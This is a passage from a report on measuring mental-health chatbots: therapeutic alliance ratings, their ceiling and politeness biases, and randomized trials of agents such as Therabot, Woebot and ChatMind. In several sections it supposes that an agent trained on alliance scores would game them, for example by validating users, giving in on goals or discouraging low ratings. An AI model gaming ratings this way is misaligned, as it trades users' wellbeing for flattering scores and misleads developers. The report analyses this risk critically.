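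There is reasonable evidence against the last explanation. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, pooled 60 samples to examine whether the alliance is just a by-product of client characteristics or of other things that happen in treatment. Initial symptom severity, at least, does not seem to account for the link between alliance and outcome.

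To separate the other two explanations, researchers follow the same person from session to session. Studies usually compare clients with each other to see whether those with a better alliance end up with fewer symptoms. A within-patient study compares each client with their own average. For Dana, the invented user from earlier, it would test whether rating Tuesday's session higher than she usually does is followed by lower symptoms than usual the next week.

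Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this with 17 datasets from nine countries, covering 5,350 patients and the first seven sessions. Patients usually rated their symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end. Both directions showed up:

| Direction | Usual gap between ratings | Standardized effect (95% interval) |
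|---|---|---|
| Better alliance than usual, then symptoms at the next session | About a week | −0.065 (−0.092 to −0.038) |
| Worse symptoms than usual, then alliance at the end of the same session | About 50 minutes | −0.148 (−0.215 to −0.081) |

The second effect is more than twice as large as the first, which means that an alliance score partly reflects how the person felt on arrival. If a user has just found a new job, for example, the agent will probably get a better rating as a result. The difference in size does not prove that relief improves the alliance more than the alliance brings relief, because effects usually fade with time and the first one had a week to fade.

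In these data, alliance has a small effect on later symptoms. If Dana's depression score normally moves about 3 points around her own average, a session with an alliance one standard deviation better than usual predicts a score 0.2 points lower a week later. That difference is too small to detect in a single user. The effect was also weaker in patients with more severe symptoms, who have the most to gain.

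Other evidence supports some causal role for alliance. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* mentions that instrumental-variable analyses, which try to isolate differences in alliance unrelated to the client's progress, also find the link. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reviews five studies with mixed results. In one, patients used an internet programme alongside their usual treatment. Those who rated the alliance higher after three weeks improved more, even after the researchers accounted for early symptom change.

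*Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences in average alliance between therapists influenced outcomes more than differences in alliance between clients of the same therapist. A version of a support agent is more like a therapist than a client. If the finding carries over, comparing the average alliance of two versions across many users is more informative than comparing two conversations with the same version. Alliance ratings may therefore be more useful for evaluating versions than for training with a reward for each conversation, which depends on comparing conversations with the same version.

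### High marks and good manners

Alliance ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025), *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, 141 American adolescents either used the chatbot Woebot or attended group therapy by video for four weeks, then completed the WAI-SR. The median bond score was 4.30 out of 5 for Woebot and 4.25 for group therapy. Among Woebot users who answered every question, the median was 4.50, so half of them scored within half a point of the maximum.

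Scores crowd toward the top of the alliance scale, which limits how much improvement it can record. The average total for Woebot was 3.73, with a standard deviation of 0.69. If each standard deviation corresponds to 1.4 PHQ-9 points, a benefit of 3.7 points, which most users would notice, would require the alliance score to rise by about 2.6 standard deviations, or 1.8 points. The average user would then have to give a score of 5.5 on a scale that ends at 5. Training can therefore push the rating to its ceiling before the increase accounts for a benefit of that size.

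The SRS has the same problem by design. Its cut-off of 36 out of 40 is an average of 9 out of 10 on each line, so all sessions from acceptable to superb score within the top four points.

Politeness explains some of the high marks. Flückiger and colleagues warn in their session-by-session study that patients who see themselves as too friendly may report strong alliances because it seems proper. They may also hesitate to report a rupture, a moment when the relationship goes wrong. Ruptures are common, and therapy tends to end less well when nobody repairs them. The ratings are therefore least trustworthy about ruptures, which a developer would most want to know about.

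The timing of a rating also affects it. In a study of panic disorder, patients rated the alliance before and after each session, and their ratings rose during sessions and fell again between them. A form shown at the end of a chat therefore records the rating at its highest. Asking at the start of the next conversation would give a less inflated rating, but it would miss users who never come back.

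People may well be less polite to software. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), participants generally found it easier to be honest with the chatbot than with a human therapist. However, they were comparing how easily they could talk about themselves, which doesn't show whether they would also criticize the chatbot freely, particularly if the chatbot itself asks for the rating.

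### Giving the ratings to human therapists

Therapists who practise feedback-informed treatment review the client's ORS and SRS scores with them at every session and adjust the treatment when the scores are poor. Randomized trials have compared therapy in which the therapist sees the scores with ordinary therapy. The benefit for symptoms has been small on average and has varied a good deal between settings.

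Critics of the more favourable trials point out that the scales' developers ran several of the trials, and that some trials used the ORS both as the feedback and as the measure of success. A client who goes through the ORS with a kind therapist every week has reasons other than feeling better to give higher scores. This objection is stronger for a support agent that learns from the scores, because the agent can try thousands of ways to raise them.

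Feedback also depends on low scores, because a therapist can learn from a 6 but can do little with a row of tens. Using the SRS as a reward instead strengthens whatever prevents low scores, including behaviour that makes dissatisfied users less likely to say so. Using the score only as feedback avoids this problem. The ratings could also show which users need help from a person. Flückiger and colleagues call for better ways to identify patients who have severe symptoms and a weak alliance and do not improve early on.

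### The scores chatbots get

Several chatbots have alliance scores close to those of human therapists. The best known is Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College that was tested in a trial with 210 adults. According to a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, users gave it an average of 3.59 on the Working Alliance Inventory, similar to scores for traditional outpatient therapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) went a little further, reporting that people could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to a mental health professional. In The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the psychiatrist John Torous, who was not involved in the trial, also called the bond promising because the alliance is often among the best predictors of how well therapy works.

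| Chatbot | Who rated it | Alliance score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health) | Adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | 3.59 (SD 1.27) | Scores from other studies of outpatient therapy |
| Woebot (Gleason and colleagues) | Adolescents aged 13 to 17, after four weeks | 3.73 (SD 0.69) | Group therapy in the same trial: 3.63 (SD 0.74) |
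| Spring Health prototype (Graupensperger and colleagues) | Adults with mostly mild to moderate symptoms, after one week | Just above the middle of the scale | None |

Therabot's trial had a waitlist control group and no human therapists, so the comparison relies on scores that different people gave other helpers in separate studies. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's researchers, told The Star that he hoped for a direct comparison with therapists. Ratings of Therabot also varied widely. If its users answered on the usual five-point scale, a standard deviation of 1.27 means that a sizeable minority felt little alliance.

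The Woebot trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned adolescents to the chatbot or to human-led groups. But the groups met four times by video, and teenagers can get closer to a therapist in other settings. The researchers, some of whom worked for Woebot's maker, also had to estimate the final answers of more than a quarter of the participants. The subscale scores are more revealing than the total. Woebot scored 3.81 for goals and 3.26 for tasks, while the groups scored 3.55 and 3.25. The bond scores were excellent, but many adolescents in both conditions were unsure that what they were doing would help.

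Spring Health, an American mental health company, ran the pilot with 125 adults who tried an early prototype for two weeks. The company paid them $50 for each week they used it for an hour, so the people rating it had a reason to keep using it besides liking it. Alliance ratings were higher in the second and third groups, who tried revised versions, than in the first. Such ratings are appealing during development because they can change within weeks of a redesign.

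Further results from the pilot make it less clear what the alliance rating measured, because for this chatbot it came close to being a customer satisfaction score. Alliance correlated at 0.81 with acceptability, a score for how much people liked the app, trusted it and found it helpful, so the two scores share about two-thirds of their variance (0.81² = 0.66).

Feeling heard and validated was the impression most closely tied to alliance, yet people who reported it at first contact did not improve significantly more over the two weeks. Those who found the replies personal, the chatbot professional, or their concerns well understood improved somewhat more, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.29. These are exploratory results from a small study without a control group, and the researchers asked about the impressions at different times in the two analyses. Still, they suggest that training on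 alliance could go wrong, because the quickest way to raise the score would be to validate people more. The mood proxy also rewarded validation when Dana's agent approved of cancelling the dinner.

### When "therapist" becomes "Woebot"

Gleason and colleagues adapted the WAI-SR by replacing the word "therapist" with "Woebot". The change is probably trivial for some items, such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on", which makes sense for a program that asks about goals and follows up on them.

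Bond items are harder to carry over to chatbots. One sample item quoted in Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis is "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". A client who answers this about a person is judging that person's motives, and can be right or wrong. If the item is about a chatbot, agreeing with it could mean that the user believes the program has feelings, that its replies sound caring, or that its makers seem to have good intentions. Two users with the same experience could give opposite answers by reading the item differently. A sceptic who found the chatbot very useful might score it low on this item, while someone who mistakes it for a caring being might score it high.

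Even with human therapists, the meaning of an item can change during treatment. Flückiger and colleagues note that feeling appreciated by a therapist may mean one thing in the first session and another after the two have worked through something painful. Graupensperger and colleagues argue that alliance with an AI should not be interpreted by the same benchmarks as alliance with a therapist. If they are right, Therabot's 3.59 and the similar average for outpatient therapy do not measure the same thing, even though they use the same scale.

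A developer can test this. Interviewers can ask users what they had in mind when they answered each item. With a few hundred responses, statisticians can check whether the items correlate with one another for chatbot users as they do for therapy clients. The most useful test is whether alliance with the chatbot in the first week predicts a lower PHQ-9 score two months later, after adjusting for symptoms at the start and any early improvement. Until someone has shown this for an agent, it is only a hypothesis that the 0.278 from human therapy applies to it.

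A therapist and client can come to agree on goals by working them out together, as in the exchange about the diary, or because the therapist gives in. Both produce a high score for agreement at the end of the session, and giving in is easier, so an agent trained on the score would probably have told that client to forget the diary.

### A bond with a helper or with a product

A therapist hopes that a client will eventually manage without therapy, but the maker of an app that charges by the month has less reason to want this. A bond score cannot be used to tell whether a user trusts the agent enough to do difficult things or just likes having it around.

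In the Woebot trial, two adolescents told the researchers, unprompted, that they missed "their" Woebot after the four weeks ended. Gleason and colleagues see this as a sign of how powerful the approach is, and suggest that some users may benefit from longer access. But both users in the chatbot group who had an adverse event, one with worsening anxiety and one with intrusive thoughts, also reported missing it. The researchers judged that Woebot had not caused either event, and two cases are too few to show otherwise. Still, they show that a user who misses a chatbot may have been helped by it, may be coping poorly without it, or both.

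Nearby's *Therapeutic alliance with AI* (2026), a company blog post, describes a survey of 527 users of another chatbot, Clare. Their average WAI-SR score was 3.76. Alliance was higher among lonely users (correlation 0.25) and among those with marked symptoms of anxiety or depression (0.37). This may be harmless, if the people who need support most make the best use of it. But people with few other relationships may instead rate the bond highly because they have little to compare it with. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an app could raise its average alliance score by attracting lonelier users, without improving the agent.

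Reporting goal, task and bond scores separately helps developers see when users have become fonder of an agent without becoming more convinced that the work is useful. For example, a new version might raise the bond score while the task score stays at 3.3. The developer should then check users' symptoms and dependence before releasing that version.

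## What randomized trials of therapy chatbots measured and found

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a support agent or a comparison group, so the passage of time and regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. The main trials reported in 2025 and 2026 differed widely in whom they recruited and, more importantly, in what they gave their comparison groups.

| Agent | Participants | Comparison group | Main outcomes | Assessed after | Result |
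|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder symptoms | Waitlist | Symptoms of each condition | 4 weeks | More improvement than on the waitlist for all three |
| ChatMind | 147 English-speaking adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT, or assessment only | PHQ-9, GAD-7, a second depression scale, well-being | 3 weeks | PHQ-9 fell more with either chatbot than with neither; no other clear differences |
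| Two AI therapies for social anxiety | 102 adults in Sweden | Waitlist | Social anxiety | 4 weeks, and a month later | No clear difference at 4 weeks; one therapy ahead a month later |
| A maternal health chatbot | 400 new and expectant mothers from US minority groups | Monthly children's books | GAD-7, PHQ-9 | 12 months | No difference |
| Woebot | 141 US adolescents seeking treatment | Group therapy by video | Feasibility and acceptability, then PHQ-8 | 4 weeks | Not worse than group therapy by more than 2 points |
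| Kai | 995 distressed university students | Face-to-face group therapy, or waitlist | Anxiety and other symptoms | 12 weeks, and 3 months later | Less anxiety than after group therapy |

Trials of this kind go back to 2017, when Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested Woebot with young adults. Woebot teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Gleason and colleagues describe the early evidence that Woebot reduces depression as preliminary. In the later version they tested with adolescents, users still choose some of their answers from ready-made replies. Therabot, ChatMind and the two Swedish therapies use generative models that compose their own replies, so evidence about the early Woebot may not apply to them.

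### Chatbots against a waitlist

Therabot, which Dartmouth College developed and tested, has the most striking results. For four weeks, 106 people could talk to it on their phones while 104 others were on a waitlist. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the chatbot group improved more than the waitlist group on depression, anxiety and disordered eating. Technology Networks' *AI Therapy Chatbot Delivers Results in Depression and Anxiety Treatment* reports average reductions among users of 51% in depression, 31% in generalized anxiety, and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Users spent about six hours with Therabot in total, and nearly three-quarters of them were receiving no other treatment at the time.

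The 51% reduction is measured against users' own earlier scores, so it does not show whether the chatbot's benefit exceeds the minimal important difference. If the depressed users started with an average PHQ-9 score of 16, for example, a 51% reduction would be about 8 points, more than twice the average threshold of 3.7 points. But people on a waitlist usually improve too. The chatbot's advantage would be 6 points if their scores fell by 2, but only 3 points, which is below the threshold, if they fell by 5.

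*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people on a waitlist can improve. The trial assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to three groups of 34. One group used an AI version of CBT for four weeks, another used an AI version of psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden feelings behind the anxiety, and the third waited. Both therapies ran on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one component planning the treatment and another checking each reply before the user saw it. Users did not know which of the two therapies they were receiving.

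The trial's primary outcome was a 17-item social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 were secondary outcomes.

| Average score | Before | After 4 weeks | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety, waitlist | 41.4 | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| Social anxiety, psychodynamic | 39.2 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Social anxiety, CBT | 41.4 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| PHQ-9, waitlist | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
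| PHQ-9, psychodynamic | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| PHQ-9, CBT | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Social anxiety fell by more than 8 points in both therapy groups, but it also fell by almost 6 points in the waitlist group, which received nothing. Without that comparison, both therapies would have looked successful. After allowing for missing answers, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated that the psychodynamic group ended 5.3 points below the waitlist group (95% interval from 12.7 below to 2.2 above) and the CBT group 2.2 points below it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

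Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the weekly questionnaires may have helped people on the waitlist by making them notice what they were avoiding. They add that people may interpret the questions differently after answering them several times, but acknowledge that both explanations are speculative. Regression to the mean probably contributed too, since everyone had to score above a cut-off on a related questionnaire to take part.

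A month later, the psychodynamic group was 7.9 points below the waitlist, a statistically significant difference, and the CBT group was 6.2 points below, which was not significant. The psychodynamic group had started 2.3 points lower than the waitlist, so its result is weaker evidence for that version than it seems. From its own starting point, the psychodynamic group improved by 5.6 points more than the waitlist, and the CBT group by 6.2 points more. The researchers' analysis plan had also limited comparisons with the waitlist to the end of treatment, and they had not published a plan in advance. The agents may well have a benefit that takes time to appear, but another trial would have to confirm it.

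On the PHQ-9, the psychodynamic group ended 0.1 points below the waitlist and the CBT group 1.7 points below. The GAD-7 differences were 0.7 and 0.3 points. All four differences were far smaller than the thresholds for a noticeable improvement, and none was statistically significant.

For depression, though, comparing final scores made the agents look less effective, because the two therapy groups began 2.2 and 1.5 points above the waitlist on the PHQ-9. Measured by change from the starting score, they improved by 2.3 and 3.2 points more than the waitlist. The fairest estimate is somewhere between the final-score and change-score results, because a group that starts high by chance also tends to fall further. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues put the minimal important difference at about 3 points for people who start at 10, so the agents may have had an important effect on depression, but the trial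 did not demonstrate one.

After four weeks, 12 of the 34 people in the psychodynamic group, 10 of the 34 in the CBT group and 5 of the 34 on the waitlist did not complete the social anxiety questionnaire. Two of the researchers declared a competing interest because they had published a self-help book that inspired the content of the AI therapies.

### ChatMind and ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app for solution-focused therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind asks what the problem is and what the user hopes for, then helps find a small step towards it. One group was told to complete nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks, and another to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in the questionnaires at the start and end,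 and was asked not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

PHQ-9 scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the assessment-only group, by 2.7 points with ChatMind and 2.5 points with ChatGPT.

Neither benefit reached the average minimal important difference. Kuta and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they appear to have swapped the thresholds they cite from Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, giving 3.3 points for the PHQ-9 and 3.7 for the GAD-7. Both benefits would meet Kounali and colleagues' lower threshold of about 2 points. An average benefit of 2.7 points could also mean that half the users benefited by more than 5 points and the other half did not benefit.

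The evidence for even this benefit is fragile. Kuta and colleagues tested eight predictions about ChatMind. With that many tests, one may appear significant by chance, so they applied a correction. The corrected p-value for the PHQ-9 result was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But they used one-sided tests, which only detect an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.09. The ChatGPT result was exploratory and had no correction.

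ChatMind's advantage over no chatbot was also smaller and not significant on the second depression scale, which measures impairment as well as severity. The effect size was 0.25, compared with 0.47 on the PHQ-9. (An effect size is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison across scales.) Anxiety and well-being did not differ significantly between the groups either. Kuta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may affect symptoms more than daily life, but with groups this small, the two depression scales could easily differ by chance.

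Nor did the trial show that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference on the PHQ-9 extends from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The researchers had calculated that 16 people per group would be enough, but only to detect a very large effect. Comparing two decent agents takes many more. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

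number per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation in this trial was about 5.7 points, so detecting a 1-point difference between two agents would take about 520 people per group (16 × 5.7²). If 37% failed to return the final questionnaire, the developer would have to recruit about 825 per group. Adjusting for starting scores lowers the number, but comparing every new version this way would still require a great many users.

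Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, even though the researchers counted a ChatMind session as completed once a user started it. Accessing ChatMind required a promotional code, which may have discouraged some people. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants returned the final survey, a loss of 37%, but a table lists 76 dropouts, or 52%. The researchers recruited partly through VOS, a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind, so some participants were already customers of a related product.

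### A year with a maternal health chatbot

The longest of these trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the paper, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. Researchers enrolled 400 people from racial or ethnic minorities in 49 US states and the District of Columbia who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative maternal health chatbot and half received a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points better than the book group on the PHQ-9 and 0.10 points worse on the GAD-7. The 95% intervals rule out an average benefit of more than about 1 point on either scale.

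This result is much more precise than those from Sweden or ChatMind, but it concerns a different kind of agent. The trial's size and entry criteria closely match those in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a listing for a chatbot that answers questions about maternal and infant health. If the agent was Rosie, the trial tested whether health information and a chat about it reduce distress, not whether a chatbot can provide therapy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would then be the likely funder, because the University of Maryland's *$3.7M NIH Grant Supports Development of Chatbot to Help New Moms, Babies* describes an NIH grant for Rosie.

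The entry criteria did not require any symptoms either, and participants who were not depressed had little room to improve. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about 1 in 8 women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth. If one-eighth of the participants had such symptoms, and the chatbot lowered their PHQ-9 scores by 3.7 points while doing nothing for everyone else, the overall average would fall by 3.7 / 8 = 0.46 points. That is well within the trial's 95% interval, which runs from a benefit of 1.05 points to a harm of 0.59. The trial found no benefit on average, but testing whether the chatbot helps depressed mothers requires recruiting people with elevated scores.

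Within the chatbot group, mothers who used it more slept longer but were more anxious. As Yesil notes, anxious mothers may have turned to the chatbot more often, or the conversations may have made them more anxious. Randomization cannot resolve this, because the mothers chose how much to use it. For the same reason, a developer who finds that heavy users of an agent are doing well or badly cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is the cause.

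### Comparisons with group therapy

Gleason and colleagues used a noninferiority design to test whether Woebot was nearly as good as group CBT, an existing treatment, rather than whether it works. Before the trial, they set a margin of 2 points on the PHQ-8, the largest disadvantage they would accept. They would declare Woebot "noninferior" if the whole 95% interval for the difference excluded any disadvantage larger than that.

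After four weeks, the average PHQ-8 score was 0.67 points lower with Woebot than with group therapy, a difference far too small for patients to notice. The interval ran from 2.30 points lower to 0.96 points higher, and Woebot passed because the upper end was below 2. (The paper's abstract gives the upper end as 0.82, which would also pass.)

It is less clear that either treatment helped much. Scores fell by less than 2 points in each group, from 10.7 to 8.8 with Woebot and from 11.2 to 9.4 with group therapy. The margin was larger than the therapy group's improvement, so a chatbot that did nothing could, in principle, have stayed within it. The trial had no untreated group, so Gleason and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from treatment and how much from regression to the mean in adolescents who had just sought help.

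The researchers also shortened the comparison treatment, cutting the hospital's usual six group sessions to four so that both treatments lasted the same length of time. They cite evidence that brief CBT works and argue that the four sessions kept its main elements. Even so, a comparison with the full programme would have been a harder test.

The researchers planned to enrol 260 adolescents and enrolled 141, partly because some were tired of video calls. Forty of them (28%) did not provide complete final depression scores, in 12 cases because an automatic reminder failed. The researchers estimated the missing values, but Woebot also met the margin when they analysed only complete answers. Several of the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot.

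ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used the Kai chatbot for 12 weeks had lower anxiety scores than students in face-to-face group therapy. That is impressive for such a cheap intervention, but it does not show that chatbots are better than therapists in general, because group therapy differs from individual therapy. In a group, a student shares the therapist's time and has to talk about problems in front of others, which may be especially hard for anxious people.

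### How the comparison group changes the answer

Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many trials, that shows how much the comparison group can matter. Short-term psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety was much better than a waitlist (effect size 0.97) but about as good as other active treatments (effect size 0.01).

| Comparison group | What a difference would mean | What could produce it besides the agent's therapeutic skill |
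|---|---|---|
| Waitlist or assessment only | Getting the agent is better than getting nothing | Hope, attention, time spent on one's problems, disappointment at having to wait |
| Information, such as a self-help booklet | The agent adds something to reading | Hope and the novelty of a chatbot |
| General chatbot | The specialized design adds something to an ordinary assistant | Differences in the underlying model, convenience or the amount of use |
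| Human care | The agent is better or worse than that particular service | A weak version of the human service, or people's preference for one format |

A waitlist can also make a chatbot look better because people who expect to receive an app in four weeks have a reason not to look for other help in the meantime. In the Swedish trial, the waitlist group's average depression score rose while its average social anxiety score fell, so waiting did not have a consistent effect across questionnaires. For developers, a waitlist is a problem because it is the easiest comparison to beat.

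Gleason and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 66 trials, mostly with adults, that found a similar pattern for mental health apps. The apps did better than inactive comparisons such as waitlists, information and placebo-like activities. They did not differ significantly from face-to-face treatment, but few trials had made that comparison, so this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent.

Pooling more chatbot trials does not remove the problem, because the average depends on which comparisons and agents the trials used. Kuta and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses found short-term reductions in depression, but mixed generative chatbots with older ones that follow rules or retrieve prepared replies. A 2025 meta-analysis of trials with young people included only three studies of generative agents. How well a pooled effect for "AI chatbots" applies to a current language model depends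 partly on how many of the trials tested one.

A general chatbot is probably the most useful comparison for most developers of specialized agents, because many potential users already turn to one for emotional support. The chatbot also has to be recent. This trial compared ChatMind with the free version of ChatGPT from the winter of 2024–25, which mostly ran on GPT-4o, so its results can't show whether newer assistants would do better or worse.

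### Questionnaires from people who know their group

Unlike patients in a drug trial, who can be given an identical-looking placebo, people in a chatbot trial know whether they are receiving the treatment. When they also rate their own symptoms, this knowledge can affect the scores. Someone who expected the chatbot to help may remember the past two weeks more favourably, and someone who liked it may want to give the researchers good news. Someone who wanted the chatbot but got only questionnaires may report worse symptoms out of disappointment.

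A small bias in how participants report their symptoms could produce effects of this size. ChatMind's 2.7-point advantage over the assessment-only group equals a one-step change, such as from "more than half the days" to "several days", on fewer than three of the nine PHQ-9 answers. The advantage may be real, but unblinded self-report cannot rule out reporting bias as the cause.

Kuta and colleagues' participants were probably inclined to judge ChatMind favourably. Their average attitude towards AI therapy at the start was about 3 on a scale where 4 meant enthusiastic. For each step up the scale, participants had about 48% higher odds of returning the final survey. The only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, so the trial mostly attracted people who wanted to use it.

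This problem affects the comparison between ChatMind and ChatGPT less, because both groups had an AI to talk to and could hope it would help. ChatMind's advantage over no chatbot largely disappeared in that comparison. Both chatbots may have helped equally, perhaps because putting a problem into words is useful in itself, or both may have benefited equally from their users' expectations. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. If only expectations were at work, anxiety and well-being might also have improved more clearly, but a trial of this size could have missed such improvements.

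Unblinded ratings do not guarantee a positive result. The Rosie maternal health trial was listed as open-label, meaning participants knew their group, yet it found no effect on self-reported symptoms. However, the comparison group also received something pleasant every month, and the chatbot was probably no longer very novel after a year.

Researchers can reduce the bias without hiding the chatbot. They can have participants interviewed by clinicians who do not know who is in which group, or give everyone a plausible agent and conceal which one the researchers expect to work. Hlynsson and colleagues used the second method for their two AI therapies, so their comparison of the two, which found no significant difference, is more trustworthy than their comparison of either with the waitlist. Researchers could also ask participants at the start how much improvement they expect, then check whether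 the benefit came from those who expected a lot.

### People who left

Missing final questionnaires make trial results uncertain even when the analysis includes everyone assigned to a group. Suppose 100 people use an agent and 65 return the final questionnaire, with an average improvement of 4 points. If the other 35 improved equally, the average for the whole group is 4 points. If they did not improve at all, it is 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 points. Any estimate for the whole group depends on an assumption about those 35 people, which statistical methods cannot verify without their scores.

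Hlynsson et al. and Kuta et al. used mixed models, which estimate how people who dropped out would have scored, based on their earlier scores and on similar people who stayed. This works if those who dropped out differed from those who stayed only in ways the researchers recorded. It fails if, for example, people delete the app because it has started to upset them. In the Swedish trial, dropout was significantly higher in the AI groups than on the waitlist, so this assumption matters more for the agents' results than for the waitlist's.

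Developers should try to collect final scores from people who have stopped using the agent. A user who quits after two conversations can still complete the PHQ-9, and that score belongs in the average. An app that measures only active users will leave out most of the people it failed to help, as well as some who recovered quickly.

### What the trials rarely measured

Most of these trials were short compared with the duration of the problems they addressed. Kuta and colleagues last measured symptoms after three weeks, so the PHQ-9, which covers the previous two weeks, still included most of the treatment period. Gleason and colleagues followed the adolescents for another month, but only to monitor safety. The Swedish trial had one month of follow-up and the Kai trial had three. Depression often returns, so a benefit at four weeks could be the start of a recovery or a temporary improvement,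 and only later measurements can show which.

Information on daily functioning was even scarcer. The second depression scale in the ChatMind trial included impairment, and it showed no significant benefit. In the maternal health trial, emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception and sleep did not differ significantly between the groups. These outcomes are harder to change than a questionnaire score, but a pleasant conversation is also less likely to inflate them. None of the trials showed that people who used a chatbot returned to work, saw their friends more often or managed better at home.

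The number of harms reported depended heavily on how researchers looked for them. Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events among their 147 participants. Hlynsson and colleagues gave users of the AI therapies a 20-item questionnaire about negative effects, and 31 of the 45 who answered (69%) reported at least one that they thought the treatment had probably caused. The most common were the resurfacing of unpleasant memories (47%) and an increase in unpleasant feelings (29%). Some of these effects can be a normal part of therapy, especially when it encourages people to face what they avoid. But the difference between the trials suggests that a report of "no adverse events" is weak evidence of safety unless researchers asked participants about harms.

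The trials also differed in their safeguards. Gleason and colleagues phoned caregivers every two weeks and had clinicians on call, and they recorded two adverse events in each group. Woebot's automatic check for alarming language raised three false alarms, including one for an adolescent who had written about "dyed" hair. In the Swedish trial, the researchers excluded people at high risk of suicide at the start but did not reassess the risk during treatment.

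The trials barely examined whether users became dependent on the agent. The ChatMind researchers did not record how long people talked to either chatbot, and the Swedish researchers could not, because the app encrypted conversations on users' devices to protect their privacy. Some participants in the Swedish trial asked for limits. One wanted the app to restrict daily and weekly use because it kept replying no matter what, which became overwhelming. To find out whether others feel this way, researchers could ask users at the end of a trial how hard it would be to stop, then measure their symptoms again after access ends.

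## Which outcomes clinicians and regulators find credible

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market software as a treatment for depression. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI medical devices, none of them for mental health, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Developers therefore have no successful application to copy, and must infer suitable outcomes from how the agency judges older software and from what its advisers said.

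Most makers of mental health apps sell them as wellness products, which the FDA does not review, so they do not have to show the agency credible outcomes. They may still need such outcomes if they want someone other than the user to pay. Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told the committee that insurers and other payers favour prescription software the FDA has cleared, and do not yet cover conversational agents that work alone.

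### The device the committee discussed

The FDA asked its advisers to imagine a patient diagnosed with major depression who is sometimes tearful as her life gets more stressful. She keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. Her doctor prescribes a support agent built on a large language model, which she uses alone at home. The agent is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

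The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records broad agreement that developers of such a product should choose outcomes that suit the condition and the people treated, including outcomes that patients report themselves. They also need new measures alongside the existing ones, and participants who resemble real patients. The committee felt that waitlists "may not be ideal controls". The approved minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), list endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning and how often the agent misses a safety problem, and recommend testing the agent under a clinician's supervision first.

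The FDA then asked about riskier versions, which people could buy without a prescription or which would diagnose depression on their own. For these, the committee wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time", though the summary gives no specific length. It also suggested that an autonomous agent might have to perform as well as one with human involvement. Members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe ones. The committee was discussing over-the-counter products, but the same reasoning applies to most of today's support agents because they also work without a clinician.

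### What a fair comparison looks like

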